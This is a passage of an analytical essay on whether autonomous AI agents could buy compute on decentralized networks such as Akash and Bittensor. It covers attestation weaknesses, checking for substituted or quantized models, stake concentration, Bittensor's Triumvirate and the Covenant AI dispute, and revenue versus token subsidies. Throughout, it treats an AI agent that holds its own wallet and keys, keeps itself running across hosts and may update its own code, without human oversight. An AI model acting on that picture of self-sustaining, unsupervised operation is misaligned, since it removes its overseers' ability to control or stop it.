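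Networks have responded to the attacks by restricting who can supply machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response either already required further approval or added it. Secret Network admits nodes hosted on Microsoft's Azure without individual approval, while others need a place on an approved list or a governance vote. Intel has designed a way for a data centre's operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular machine, but hadn't released the tools when the post appeared. These measures make forged attestations less useful by relying again on the trusted companies that the networks were meant to replace.

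A host can reuse $1,000 of attack equipment on every agent that rents from it, so a small reserve, such as $300, protects an agent only while the host has few others to rob. Running copies with different hosts keeps the agent online if one machine fails, but if each copy holds the private key, any one of the hosts could steal it.

### When the answer comes from a cheaper model

An agent can buy its inference elsewhere and keep its key away from the seller, but the seller may still cheat on quality. It can run a smaller model than it advertises, or a "quantized" version that stores each parameter less precisely. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their memory use by about three quarters.

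*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models by comparing their answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Of the 24 services tested, 11 didn't match the advertised model and another three differed substantially from it. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when bought from Google and about 37% through the resellers. If an agent's success rate fell in the same proportion, from 5% to 2.2%, it would drop below the 2.5% break-even rate in the earlier example.

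The study didn't test sellers on Akash or Bittensor, so its results don't give a rate of fraud for either. A mismatch also doesn't prove intent, since careless setup could explain it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, some of which matched a reference version only 61 to 72% of the time in how the model used tools. Still, the operators of 15 of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified didn't clearly disclose who they were, and an agent buying by wallet from unknown sellers would often be in the same position as those resellers' customers.

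Asking questions and studying the answers catches crude substitution but often misses quantization. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to tell the outputs of full-precision models from those of 8-bit versions, and they did about as well as guessing. A statistical test did better on large models, but no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Well-chosen questions can help. In a test on a very small model, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) needed about 72 queries to catch a seller using a 4-bit version for a tenth of requests, though another type of question failed.

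### Four stronger checks

On Bittensor, validators already test miners repeatedly, at no extra charge to the customer. But a miner that recognises a test can answer it with the right model and use a cheaper one for customers. Customers also usually buy through a validator or its partner, so good scores for the miners don't show which model the intermediary used.

An agent can also re-run a sample of its requests on a machine it trusts. Exact comparison rarely works, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers even with random choice turned off. They propose that the seller and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. More than 98% of text tokens then match. From the remaining differences, the checker can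 detect a 4-bit version of the model within about 300 text tokens, but needs thousands to detect subtler changes.

Checking is cheaper than generating, because the checker can process a finished answer all at once, typically three to five times as fast. Re-running one answer in 20 would therefore add roughly 1 to 2% to the inference bill, besides the cost of getting a machine ready. If a seller cheats on a fraction f of requests and the agent re-runs n of them at random, the chance of missing every dishonest answer is

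(1 − f)ⁿ

Even if each check were conclusive, the agent would need 29 checks for a 95% chance of catching a seller that cheats on 10% of requests, and 299 if the seller cheats on 1%. Getting caught deters a seller only if it has something to lose, and an anonymous seller with no deposit might open a new wallet. If cheating saves one cent a request and the agent checks one request in 100, the seller must lose more than $1 when caught for the checks to deter it.

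Checking an answer by re-running the request requires an open-weight model and usually a seller willing to share its seed. Without the seed, the agent can still check requests that turn off random choice, but a seller could answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. Some schemes instead have the seller send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. The version by Karvonen and colleagues detects 4-bit models from two text tokens. It shows that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. However, a seller that has to run the right model anyway saves little by producing the text another way.

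Attestation can cover the model as well as the agent. The seller runs the model in an enclave, and the processor's statement identifies the software and the model's parameters. Cai and colleagues found that using an enclave reduced an H100's output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a reduction of 4 to 8% on the same type of GPU. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report 1 to 3% with careful configuration and 30 to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. Attestation is efficient enough for everyday use, but a seller that can forge the statement can run any model.

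A cryptographic proof lets the buyer check an answer without trusting the seller's hardware. The seller publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, the seller sends a zero-knowledge proof that the answer follows from the prompt and those parameters, and the buyer can usually check the proof within seconds. Producing the proof is slow. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) projects about 14 minutes for one pass through GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. Proofs for larger models are improving quickly. *Sable* (2026) proves inference by a 32-billion-parameter model in 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and text token than the earlier system zkLLM, partly because of a faster GPU.

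Even so, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times among the published systems that give a figure. A tenfold increase would raise the cost of an attempt in the earlier example from $0.50 to $5, and the break-even success rate from 2.5% to 25%. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that existing proofs cover a simplified version of the model and don't account for hidden prompts or reasoning. The seller can still read the agent's prompts.

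Proving only part of the calculation is much faster. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole calculation, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The buyer then checks a sample of the steps, so the guarantee is statistical.

| Check | Can the agent do it alone? | Can it work for closed models? | Added cost |
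|---|---|---|---|
| Validators' scores | No | Yes, for judging quality | Emissions pay for it |
| Re-running a sample | Only with random choice turned off | Only if the developer does it | About 1–2% for one answer in 20 |
| Attestation | No, the seller needs an enclave | Yes, if the developer allows it | About 1–15%, or up to 40% if badly configured |
| Full cryptographic proof | No, the seller must produce it | Yes | About 10 to 1,000 times slower |

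For an agent on a small budget, re-running a few answers from an open-weight model is the most practical choice. Attestation also helps when the seller offers it, especially if the prompts are private.

### Who the agent still has to trust

An agent in an enclave relies on the chip maker to design the hardware correctly and protect the keys behind its attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep copies of the root keys for every processor they ship, and that a government could compel the companies to hand them over. The post describes this as speculation.

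An agent also has to verify the signed statements, either with its own software or through a service run by Nvidia or Intel. If that service wrongly approves a machine, the agent might send its key to a thief. If the service goes offline, an agent without other software might be unable to approve a new host when it needs one.

The person who can update the agent's code may have the most power. Phala, which hosts agents in enclaves, describes their code as immutable "unless the developer redeploys a new signed build". An enclave also protects malicious updates. If a new version inherits the wallet key, a developer can add an instruction to send away the money, and an attestation of the old version won't reveal this change. Preventing all updates removes this risk, but then nobody can fix a bug or adapt the agent when Akash moves its marketplace to Solana. An agent that updates itself avoids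 both problems only if it can judge new code well enough to reject malicious updates.

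## Who controls the networks

An enclave may protect an agent from the owner of one machine, but not from the people who run the network. Thousands of people may own a network's machines while a few decide what software the network uses. Control has at least four layers, and a network can be decentralized in one and centralized in another.

| Layer | Who has power there | What they could do to an agent |
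|---|---|---|
| Machines | Providers and miners | Refuse its work or switch it off |
| Voting stake | Large token holders and the validators they back | Cut its mining income or outvote it |
| Code and upgrades | Whoever approves new software for the blockchain | Change any rule, including who gets paid |
| Websites | Companies that take customers' orders | Cancel its key or account |

An agent can usually replace a hostile provider with another one. It can't escape a hostile upgrade without leaving the network.

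### How concentrated is Bittensor's stake?

Lui and Sun argued that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality, and they also measured how unevenly its stake was spread. Their data cover 121,567 wallets, with 6,664,830 daily entries. About 107,000 of the wallets belonged to miners and 38,000 to validators. These counts overlap because some wallets had different roles on different subnets.

One of their measures is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every wallet holds the same amount and approaches 1 when a single wallet holds everything. It is the average difference between two wallets' holdings, divided by twice the average holding:

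G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of wallets, xᵢ is what wallet i holds and x̄ is the average. Another measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), adds up the squares of the holders' shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

A single owner gives an HHI of 1, and ten equal owners give 0.1. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal owners that would produce the same concentration.

| Stake within a subnet | Mean, all wallets | Median, all wallets | Median, validators only |
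|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| HHI | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Share held by the top 1% of wallets | 85% | 90% | 66% |

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Rewards were less concentrated, and the top 1% of wallets received a median of 24% of them.

The Gini coefficients look extreme, but the HHI doesn't. An HHI below 0.15 counts as unconcentrated under the antitrust cut-offs that Lui and Sun quote. The two measures can differ this much because wallets with no stake raise the Gini coefficient but don't change the HHI. If ten wallets each hold a tenth of a subnet's stake and another 990 hold nothing, the Gini coefficient is 0.99, the top 1% of wallets hold everything, and six wallets, or 0.6%, form a majority. Without the empty wallets, the Gini coefficient is zero and a majority takes 60% of wallets, but that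 is still six wallets, and the HHI is 0.1 in both cases.

Bittensor's records contain many nearly empty wallets because miners need little stake to work. The records also seem to combine wallets that took part at different times, since some subnets list 10,000 to 20,000 wallets but a subnet normally has only 256 places. Validators are the better group to examine because only their stake counts in scoring. Their median HHI is 0.06, which is the concentration that about 17 holders with equal stakes would produce.

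A simpler measure is the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of entities that together control 51% of a system. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that it makes sense only where such a threshold exists, and that it ignores how the rest is distributed. Bittensor's scoring has a threshold at half the stake. In Lui and Sun's daily snapshots, about 1 to 2% of wallets typically formed a majority, which would be three to five wallets in a full subnet. That is a small group, and this count avoids the distortions in the Gini coefficient.

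But the number of wallets may not match the number of people in control. One person can run several validators, in which case even fewer people are in control. A validator's stake can also come from thousands of delegators, who could move it elsewhere if they objected to the validator's behaviour, though it's impossible to tell from the ledger how many would.

### What a majority could do

A majority of stake on a Bittensor subnet can decide miners' scores and therefore their pay, but it doesn't produce the blockchain's blocks. It therefore isn't comparable to a majority of Bitcoin's computing power, which would let an attacker block or reverse transactions, although Lui and Sun make that comparison. In a roadmap last edited on 17 February, Bittensor (2026) describes block production as "proof of authority" under the direct control of the Opentensor Foundation, the organization that created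 the network. The foundation could be a greater obstacle to an agent's payments than the largest stakeholders.

Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake, compared with about 0.5 with their agreement with other validators. This is mostly because the rules pay validators partly according to stake. If all validators' stakes grow at the same rate, their shares don't change, so the correlation suggests that large validators can keep their position, but not that they are extending it.

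To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose ignoring the part of any wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. In their data, this cap raises the share of wallets needed for a majority to around 20%. Their test assumes large holders wouldn't respond to it. A holder could avoid the cap by spreading its stake over more wallets, though it would have to pay to register each one, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

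Lui and Sun's jobs at FLock.io give them a conflict of interest, but anyone can check the ledger data. It is less clear whether the concentration is unusual. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found Gini coefficients above 0.99 for four older crypto projects (Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap). Such comparisons can also mislead. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared Chainlink and Uniswap token ownership and traced an apparent six-fold gap in concentration to how much of its own supply each project held.

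### Newer figures

Lui and Sun's data end the day before the February 2025 redesign, which gave each subnet its own token. They expected the redesign to affect concentration but left the effect for later research. They found that older and larger subnets were less concentrated, with the average HHI levelling off near 0.08 after about six months, so concentration might have fallen somewhat even without the redesign.

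*State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that the top 20 to 50 holders still owned most of the circulating tokens on many subnets in May 2026. On more than a third of subnets, the top 20 holders accounted for much of a week's trading. Gaspar owns SubnetStats, a data company that co-wrote the report, and says he would benefit from more interest in Bittensor, though these findings do not make it look good.

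About 50% of all TAO was staked to the root network, which pays stakers from all subnets, and another 21% was staked to individual subnets. The crypto exchange Kraken ran the second-largest validator on root, though much of that stake may belong to its customers. In September, Yuma, a subsidiary of the investment company DCG, passed $200 million in stake, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026), an article based on a company announcement. At that month's prices, this would be roughly a tenth of all staked TAO if the overall staking rate hadn't changed.

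Pahari (2026) argues in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that common governance rules concentrate power. Projects introduced registration, staking and delegation for security or to encourage participation. But token holders who never register or stake may have no vote, and those who delegate give their vote to someone else.

These figures suggest that large holders still matter a great deal. They do not show whether the redesign made those holders more or less powerful, or how many validators could now form a majority on each subnet.

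### Three keys for every upgrade

On Bittensor, any two of three keyholders, called the Triumvirate, can rewrite the rules that give stake its power, which makes the distribution of stake matter less. The February roadmap describes the keyholders as trusted developers whom the Opentensor Foundation appointed early in the network's history. The Nakamoto coefficient for upgrades is therefore two, or arguably one if the foundation can tell the keyholders what to sign.

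A senate of leading validators used to be a formal check on them. According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), a proposal needed the approval of more than half of the senate. According to the current version, the developers had removed the senate from the software by mid-2026, and there was no voting on the blockchain. The senate's replacement existed only as a design.

RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, a release note from August 2026, describes how an upgrade works. An automated build system signs and submits the new software, and the upgrade takes effect once the Triumvirate has signed too. Anyone can rebuild the software from the published source code and check that it matches the submitted version. An agent could learn what is about to change this way, but it couldn't vote against it.

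### A model trained by strangers

Covenant AI, a company that ran three Bittensor subnets, provides both the best evidence that decentralized work is possible on the network and the most serious public complaint about who controls it. The company trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion text tokens on one of its subnets. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) explains that people could contribute machines without permission and leave when they liked.

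Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, expensive data-centre GPUs. A participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then shared the changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146 so that an ordinary internet connection could carry them. A validator tested a sample of these updates to see whether they reduced the model's errors. If an update helped more on random data than on the participant's assigned data, the validator gave that participant a negative score, because this suggested copied work. The participants then averaged the best updates into the shared model.

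Covenant-72B performed comparably to older models trained in conventional data centres. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% and 84.3%. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 but was trained on nearly twice as much text, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison imperfect. Still, a group of largely independent machine owners completed a job that normally requires one large data centre.

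Decisions about the training run were much more centralized than the work itself. Covenant AI designed the procedure and changed it during the run, for example by extending one phase when fewer people took part than planned. Participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service, so the run also relied on an ordinary cloud company.

### Covenant's charges and Steeves's answers

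On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and introduced changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant. Steeves responded to each accusation the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

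| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of their tokens, which affected emissions as anyone's sale would |
| He removed Covenant's ability to moderate its channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability |
| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure | He didn't know what this meant |
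| He made large, visible token sales to apply pressure | The sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The two accounts of the emissions differ less than they seem to. A subnet's emissions then depended on TAO flowing in and out of it, so a large enough sale could reduce them even if the seller had no special privileges. Steeves's denial is consistent with that rule. But he confirmed selling tokens in a project he was in conflict with, and a co-founder's sale may lead other investors to sell.

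Steeves said he sold because Covenant's subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all their miners' rewards. A week later, according to Gaspar, 67 of the network's 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of theirs. A high burn rate therefore wouldn't by itself distinguish Covenant from about half the network, though this doesn't show that Steeves's reason was insincere.

Steeves did not answer the charge that he controlled the Triumvirate. Bittensor's documents support part of that charge, since they describe a foundation that appoints the keyholders and has kept operational control from the start. They don't establish that Steeves personally can direct the keyholders. His statement that he can't suspend emissions doesn't rule out a suspension, because two keyholders could approve an upgrade that suspends them.

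Gaspar is more sympathetic to Steeves and writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations. Gaspar adds that an AI wrote Dare's entire post, which might cast doubt on Covenant's motives but has little bearing on whether the charges are true. Covenant's sale of all its subnet tokens is a better reason for doubt. The sale cut the tokens' prices by as much as 40% almost at once, and TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* puts the amount that left at roughly $10 million.

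TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and to around $262 by the next morning. An agent with a $300 reserve in TAO would have lost about $67 overnight because of a dispute between two people. *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (Bevah, 2026) lists a price of $264.83 on 7 September, though many other events had affected it by then.

Covenant had released Covenant-72B under a licence that lets anyone keep using the model, so it remained available after the company left. Gaspar reports that others started training a smaller model on the abandoned subnet. A customer who depended on Covenant to run a service would have been worse off.

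### Changes since the dispute

Bittensor's main response addressed subnet ownership. Token holders can now lock a subnet's tokens to build "conviction", a score that grows with how many tokens are locked and for how long. TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping* reports that the system initially recorded these scores without letting anyone take over a subnet.

Takeovers of Bittensor subnets became possible in July 2026. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that the key with the highest conviction became a subnet's owner if the subnet was more than a year old and total conviction exceeded 10% of its outstanding tokens. In August, Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) announced a stricter rule, requiring one key to reach 18% by itself. The developers had accidentally made takeovers cheaper by changing how they counted eligible tokens.

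At the rates Arbos gives, a permanent lock reaches 63% of its full conviction after about 43 days and 86% after about 86 days. A challenger would need to lock about 28% of the eligible tokens to reach 18% in 43 days, or 21% to reach it in 86 days. Locks that support the current owner count in full immediately, which makes it easier to defend a subnet than to take one.

This makes it harder for a team like Covenant to sell everything and still keep its subnet. It also means an agent's supplier could get a new owner with different plans. On subnets where a few dozen holders own most of the tokens, those holders will decide most contests. The conviction system doesn't affect the Triumvirate, which had to approve its introduction and every later change to its rules.

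Steeves, who also goes by Const, has since conceded much of Dare's general point. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarizes an essay in which he wrote that he sets the network's direction with a small group of engineers. He argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions, and that decentralizing too early would make mediocre rules permanent. Bitcoin's founder also controlled it for about two and a half years. Steeves also wrote that anyone can already mine or start a subnet without identification, and that Bittensor didn't set aside tokens for insiders before launch.

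This is a reasonable defence of central control for a young network, and the frequent repairs to the conviction rules show why its developers want to move quickly. But it requires users to trust the people in charge. Steeves said he would not listen to "bad actors" who use decentralization as a shield for extracting money, and for now he and his colleagues decide who counts as a bad actor.

The date for the Triumvirate to give up control keeps changing. In May 2026, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that governance on the blockchain would arrive that summer. Gaspar gives the end of 2026 as the goal for full decentralization, while Steeves's later essay allowed about 18 months. Bittensor's *Releases* lists the upgrades up to October 2026, and none transfers control from the Triumvirate.

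### What the replacement would change

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated on 3 August, would let up to 20 selected people propose changes. At least two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. It would then go to up to 16 large stakeholders and up to 16 owners of highly priced subnets for review.

The reviewers would have one to two days to act. If different people filled all 32 seats, 17 votes against would cancel the proposal and 24 in favour would speed it up. Otherwise it would take effect automatically, so a reviewer who missed the vote would in practice help it pass.

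The February roadmap proposed stronger checks. Either group of 16 could have cancelled a change by itself with nine votes, and could have replaced one Triumvirate member every six months. The August plan combines the groups' votes and uses the same procedure to choose Triumvirate members as for other changes, so the Triumvirate would have to approve its own replacements. The plan would still be better than having no outside vote, but small holders, miners and customers would have no direct say.

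### Akash and Render

Akash token holders can vote on upgrades, and turnout was high in the vote on moving to Solana. But turnout is measured in staked AKT rather than people, and a validator votes on behalf of its delegators unless they vote themselves, so a few dozen validators can produce a high turnout on their own.

The validators can also stop the network. Akash's blockchain needs validators with more than two thirds of the stake to agree on each block, so if its roughly 100 validators had equal stakes, about 34 could halt it. Fewer could do so if the stakes were unequal. A halt would prevent an agent from renting a new machine or adding money to its escrow, even if every provider were still willing to serve it.

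If Akash moves its marketplace to Solana, a different and larger group of validators will record the leases. But someone will still need the power to update the marketplace's software, and on Solana a program's developers can keep that power. It may matter more to an agent whether AKT holders or a few people at Overclock Labs, the founding company, hold this power than how many validators Solana has. Overclock Labs already strongly influences what the network offers, including the planned forward market.

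Counting providers can be as misleading as counting wallets. If one of the 25 providers in Akash's planned Solana trial owned half of the machines and the other 24 shared the rest equally, the HHI would be 0.26, about the same as with four equal providers. An agent that needs an H100 has even fewer choices, because only providers with one available can bid. One company might also operate under several names. Homenode should increase the number of owners, but Akash can still control access to their machines if its software decides which home gets each request.

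The GPUs on Render belong to many operators, but the network sets their price tiers and how much new RENDER they share. OTOY, the founder's company, also has influence because the speed test that measures operators' work is based on its software. If OTOY changed the test in a way that favoured certain GPUs, their owners could earn more for the same work.

### Getting around a website

Websites are the easiest layer to control, because the company that runs one can turn a customer away without a vote. An agent that loses access to Akash Console can write new code and send its request directly to the blockchain, but one that loses access to an intermediary on Bittensor usually has to find another.

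Bittensor is planning an upgrade that could make it easier for AI agents to buy services. According to its list of releases, buyers would burn a subnet's tokens to get "service credits" with a fixed dollar value. Subnets could publish the addresses of their services, and a buyer could let a particular program spend the buyer's credits up to a daily limit. An agent could then hold credits without an account at each seller, though a seller might still refuse to serve it.

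## How much is bought, and who pays for it

An agent can rely more safely on a supplier's prices if most of its income comes from customers rather than from newly created crypto tokens. Networks and their promoters publish several measures of activity, but only one tracks what customers pay.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Registered devices | Machines that have ever signed up | Includes fake machines and ones that left |
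| Active devices | Machines online on a given day | They may have no customer |
| Leases | Rentals on Akash | A ten-minute test counts as much as a month-long rental |
| Text tokens served | Text that models read or wrote | Some of it may be free or nearly free |
| Customer payments | Money that buyers spent | May include free credits that the seller gave away |
| Emissions | New crypto tokens paid to participants | Can be high without any customers |

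These measures can differ enormously. According to Wu's figures, only 0.6 to 2% of the 327,000 devices registered on io.net were active on a typical day, and even those may have been idle. The review site Own Your Mind reports that io.net put its own revenue at more than $20 million a year, based on the first quarter of 2025. That would be 17 cents a day for each registered device, or $8 to $27 for each active one. The amount per active device is plausible given Akash's average prices of about $9 a day for an RTX 4090 and $66 for an H100. However, Wu notes that no independent body monitors how much capacity such networks have.

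### More leases and less revenue on Akash

TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarises figures for Akash that the crypto research company Messari published on 15 May 2026. Customers started 27% more leases in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter but paid 45% less.

| | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
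| New leases | About 34,300 | 43,540 |
| Average active leases | 610 | 583 |
| Lease revenue | $460,510 | $253,250 |
| Average active providers | 63 | 58 |
| Average GPUs in use | About 197 | 84 |
| Average GPU capacity | About 786 | 334 |

The average active lease brought in $4.83 a day, down from $8.21. Leases also became shorter, averaging about 29 hours compared with 39 hours the quarter before, based on the number of active leases and the rate at which new ones started. The whole network earned roughly $2,800 a day, which is what about 560 agents would spend at the $5 daily fixed cost from the earlier example.

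Suppliers' earnings fell too. The average provider took in about $4,400 over the quarter, before paying for electricity and hardware, compared with $7,300 the previous quarter. More than half of the GPU capacity disappeared. An agent that needed a single GPU could probably still find one among the 250 or so that were idle, but a few hundred such agents would have filled the network.

TokenPost gives GPU utilization as 33.7%, but 84 GPUs in use out of 334 is 25%. The higher figure is close to the ratio of GPUs in use to idle ones. Both figures are well below the 60% average that Javed's *2025 Year in Review* reported for 2025. Messari's figures also imply about 25% for the last quarter of 2025.

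Javed's annual figures show customers spending $3.15 million in 2025, up from $1.38 million in 2024. But lease revenue fell during 2025, from about $1 million in the first quarter, according to Wu, to less than half that in the fourth. Wu attributes the decline partly to the falling price of AKT, in which many customers paid. The price can't fully explain the drop in early 2026, when the number of GPUs in use also fell by more than half.

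The most widely misreported figure is Akash's "$5 million" in compute spending, which is the total since the network began. Javed's report on the first quarter of 2026 announced that Akash had "crossed an all-time high of $5 million in compute spend" during those 90 days, a cumulative figure according to its summary. Spending in 2024, 2025 and early 2026 adds up to $4.8 million, which leaves about $0.2 million for earlier years. Crouton Digital (2026) reported that Akash had reached $5 million "within just 90 days", which is nearly 20 times the actual lease revenue for the quarter.

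Customers' payments also don't cover the cost of Akash's blockchain. At the end of March, all AKT in circulation was worth roughly $131 million. The supply grows by about 8% a year, so a year's new AKT would be worth about $10 million, ten times the annual rate of lease revenue. Customers pay the providers, so the new AKT doesn't subsidize them, but its cost gives AKT holders a strong reason to stop maintaining their own blockchain and move to Solana.

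### Render, Livepeer and a conventional seller

Render doesn't disclose its revenue in dollars, but its ledger shows how many RENDER tokens have been burned through customers' payments. From these burns, Own Your Mind estimates that Render's 2025 revenue was about $1 million, less than a third of Akash's. It puts the market value of RENDER at $696 million, nearly 700 times that revenue, so investors are not valuing the token on current sales. Render issued more tokens than it burned, according to Wu, although the gap narrowed sharply in 2025.

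Livepeer, a similar network that processes video, has been growing. Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* (2026) reports Messari's finding that its customers paid a record $257,300 in the first quarter of 2026. That is about equal to Akash's total in its poor quarter. Livepeer's fees rose 34% from the previous quarter while minutes of video processed rose 72%, so the average price per minute fell 22%.

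These amounts are tiny by cloud industry standards. According to Wu, IREN, a Bitcoin mining company that now also runs GPU clusters, has one contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion. Even spread over ten years, that would be about 300 times as much each year as all of Akash's customers spent in 2025.

### Three revenue figures for Bittensor

Estimates of Bittensor's revenue differ by a factor of more than 50, partly because they count different things.

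| Estimate | Annual rate | What it is supposed to count |
|---|---|---|
| $43 million in the first quarter of 2026 | $172 million | Customers' payments to subnets |
| Artemis, a crypto data company | $17 million | Fees for registering subnets and making transactions |
| Estimate based on audits of individual subnets | $3–15 million | Customers' payments to subnets |

The highest revenue figure, $43 million, has the weakest support. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) describes it as money from real users for inference, training and computing. BlockEden.xyz sells infrastructure to crypto developers, and its listed sources for the figure are other crypto news sites. DefiLlama's *TAO* attributes the estimate to a firm called Canonical Labs. Wu repeats it in an article for the University of Cambridge, which makes it look more authoritative but adds no evidence.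 *Bittensor and TAO* (2026), a long analysis of the network's economics, treats it as unverified because its author could find no primary source or published method.

The three subnets that BlockEden.xyz names as the main contributors account for only $3.9 million, or 9%, of the $43 million quarterly total. Targon expected revenue of about $10.4 million a year, or $2.6 million a quarter. Chutes reported $1.3 million over 90 days. Templar trained Covenant-72B but didn't sell it. To make up the rest, the other 125 subnets would have to earn an average of about $1.25 million a year each, but Gaspar found only "several" subnets at $1 million or more in May 2026.

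BlockEden.xyz may also have confused investment with sales when it wrote in the same article that Chutes was the first subnet to pass $100 million in cumulative inference volume. According to Own Your Mind's *Chutes* (2026), $100 million was the market value of the subnet's tokens.

Gaspar explains that Artemis's $17 million consists of registration and transaction fees, which come largely from people who want to run subnets or trade tokens. DefiLlama puts the cost of registering a subnet at about 700 TAO, or $148,000, so around 115 registrations a year would produce the entire amount even if nobody paid for an AI model's answer.

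*Bittensor and TAO* calls $3 million to $15 million the most rigorous independent estimate of what customers pay. That range may now be slightly low, because Chutes and Targon alone would bring in $15.6 million a year if their own figures are right, and a few smaller subnets also have customers. A total of $15 million to $20 million is easier to defend than $172 million, but it relies on one company's projection and another's unaudited sales.

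Even revenue of $20 million would be small next to Bittensor's emissions. The network creates 3,600 TAO each day, worth about $279 million a year at $212 per TAO, the price DefiLlama uses. That is 14 to 19 times the estimated revenue.

### How much of Chutes' income comes from customers

The best-known subsidy estimate concerns Chutes. Pine Analytics, a crypto research firm, published it on 24 March 2026, and Wu, Own Your Mind and *Bittensor and TAO* all rely on it. Pine started from the subnet's 14.4% share of new TAO, which came to 518 TAO a day. That was worth $52 million a year at about $275 per TAO. Pine could verify only $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year from outside customers. The subsidy was therefore

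$52 million / $2.4 million ≈ 22 to $52 million / $1.3 million = 40

times what customers paid. Targon looks much healthier on the same measure. *Bittensor and TAO* sets its projected revenue of $10.4 million against $18 million in emissions, a ratio of 1.7. Targon also persuaded Dippy, an AI character app with more than 8 million users, to move all its servers there, though heavy reliance on one customer is a risk of its own.

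TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* reports that Seth Bloomberg of the investment firm Unsupervised Capital argues that Pine's revenue figure for Chutes was out of date. Chutes took in $1.3 million over 90 days, or $5.2 million a year, which is two to four times Pine's estimate. This is Chutes' own figure, which the subnet's team presented in a public update described in TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS*.

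| Assumptions | Subsidy per year | Customer payments per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine's estimate | $52 million | $1.3–2.4 million | 22–40 |
| Newer revenue | $52 million | $5.2 million | 10 |
| Newer revenue, TAO at $212 | $40 million | $5.2 million | 8 |

Bloomberg also noted that Chutes was receiving no new TAO by then, which by Pine's method means it had no subsidy. TAO Daily's *Chutes Emissions Are at a Post-dTAO Low* confirms that Chutes' share of new TAO had dropped sharply under the inflow rule then in force.

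Bloomberg's conclusion that Chutes can do without emissions confuses emissions of TAO with emissions of the subnet's own token. Chutes' participants were still receiving up to 7,200 of the subnet's tokens a day. At 0.072 TAO each, those would be worth the same 518 TAO a day that Pine counted, and Gaspar reports that the token had traded near 0.10 TAO in February. The tokens are valuable only while somebody will buy them, so when Chutes receives no new TAO, the investors who buy its tokens pay the subsidy.

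Bloomberg is right that Pine's 14.4% is a poor guide to the present, because Bittensor has since returned to a price rule. At the start of May 2026, the prices of all subnet tokens added up to 1.40 TAO, and no subnet had stayed above 0.10 TAO for long. A share based purely on price would therefore have been at most about 7%. The July change, which favours large subnets, could raise that share considerably.

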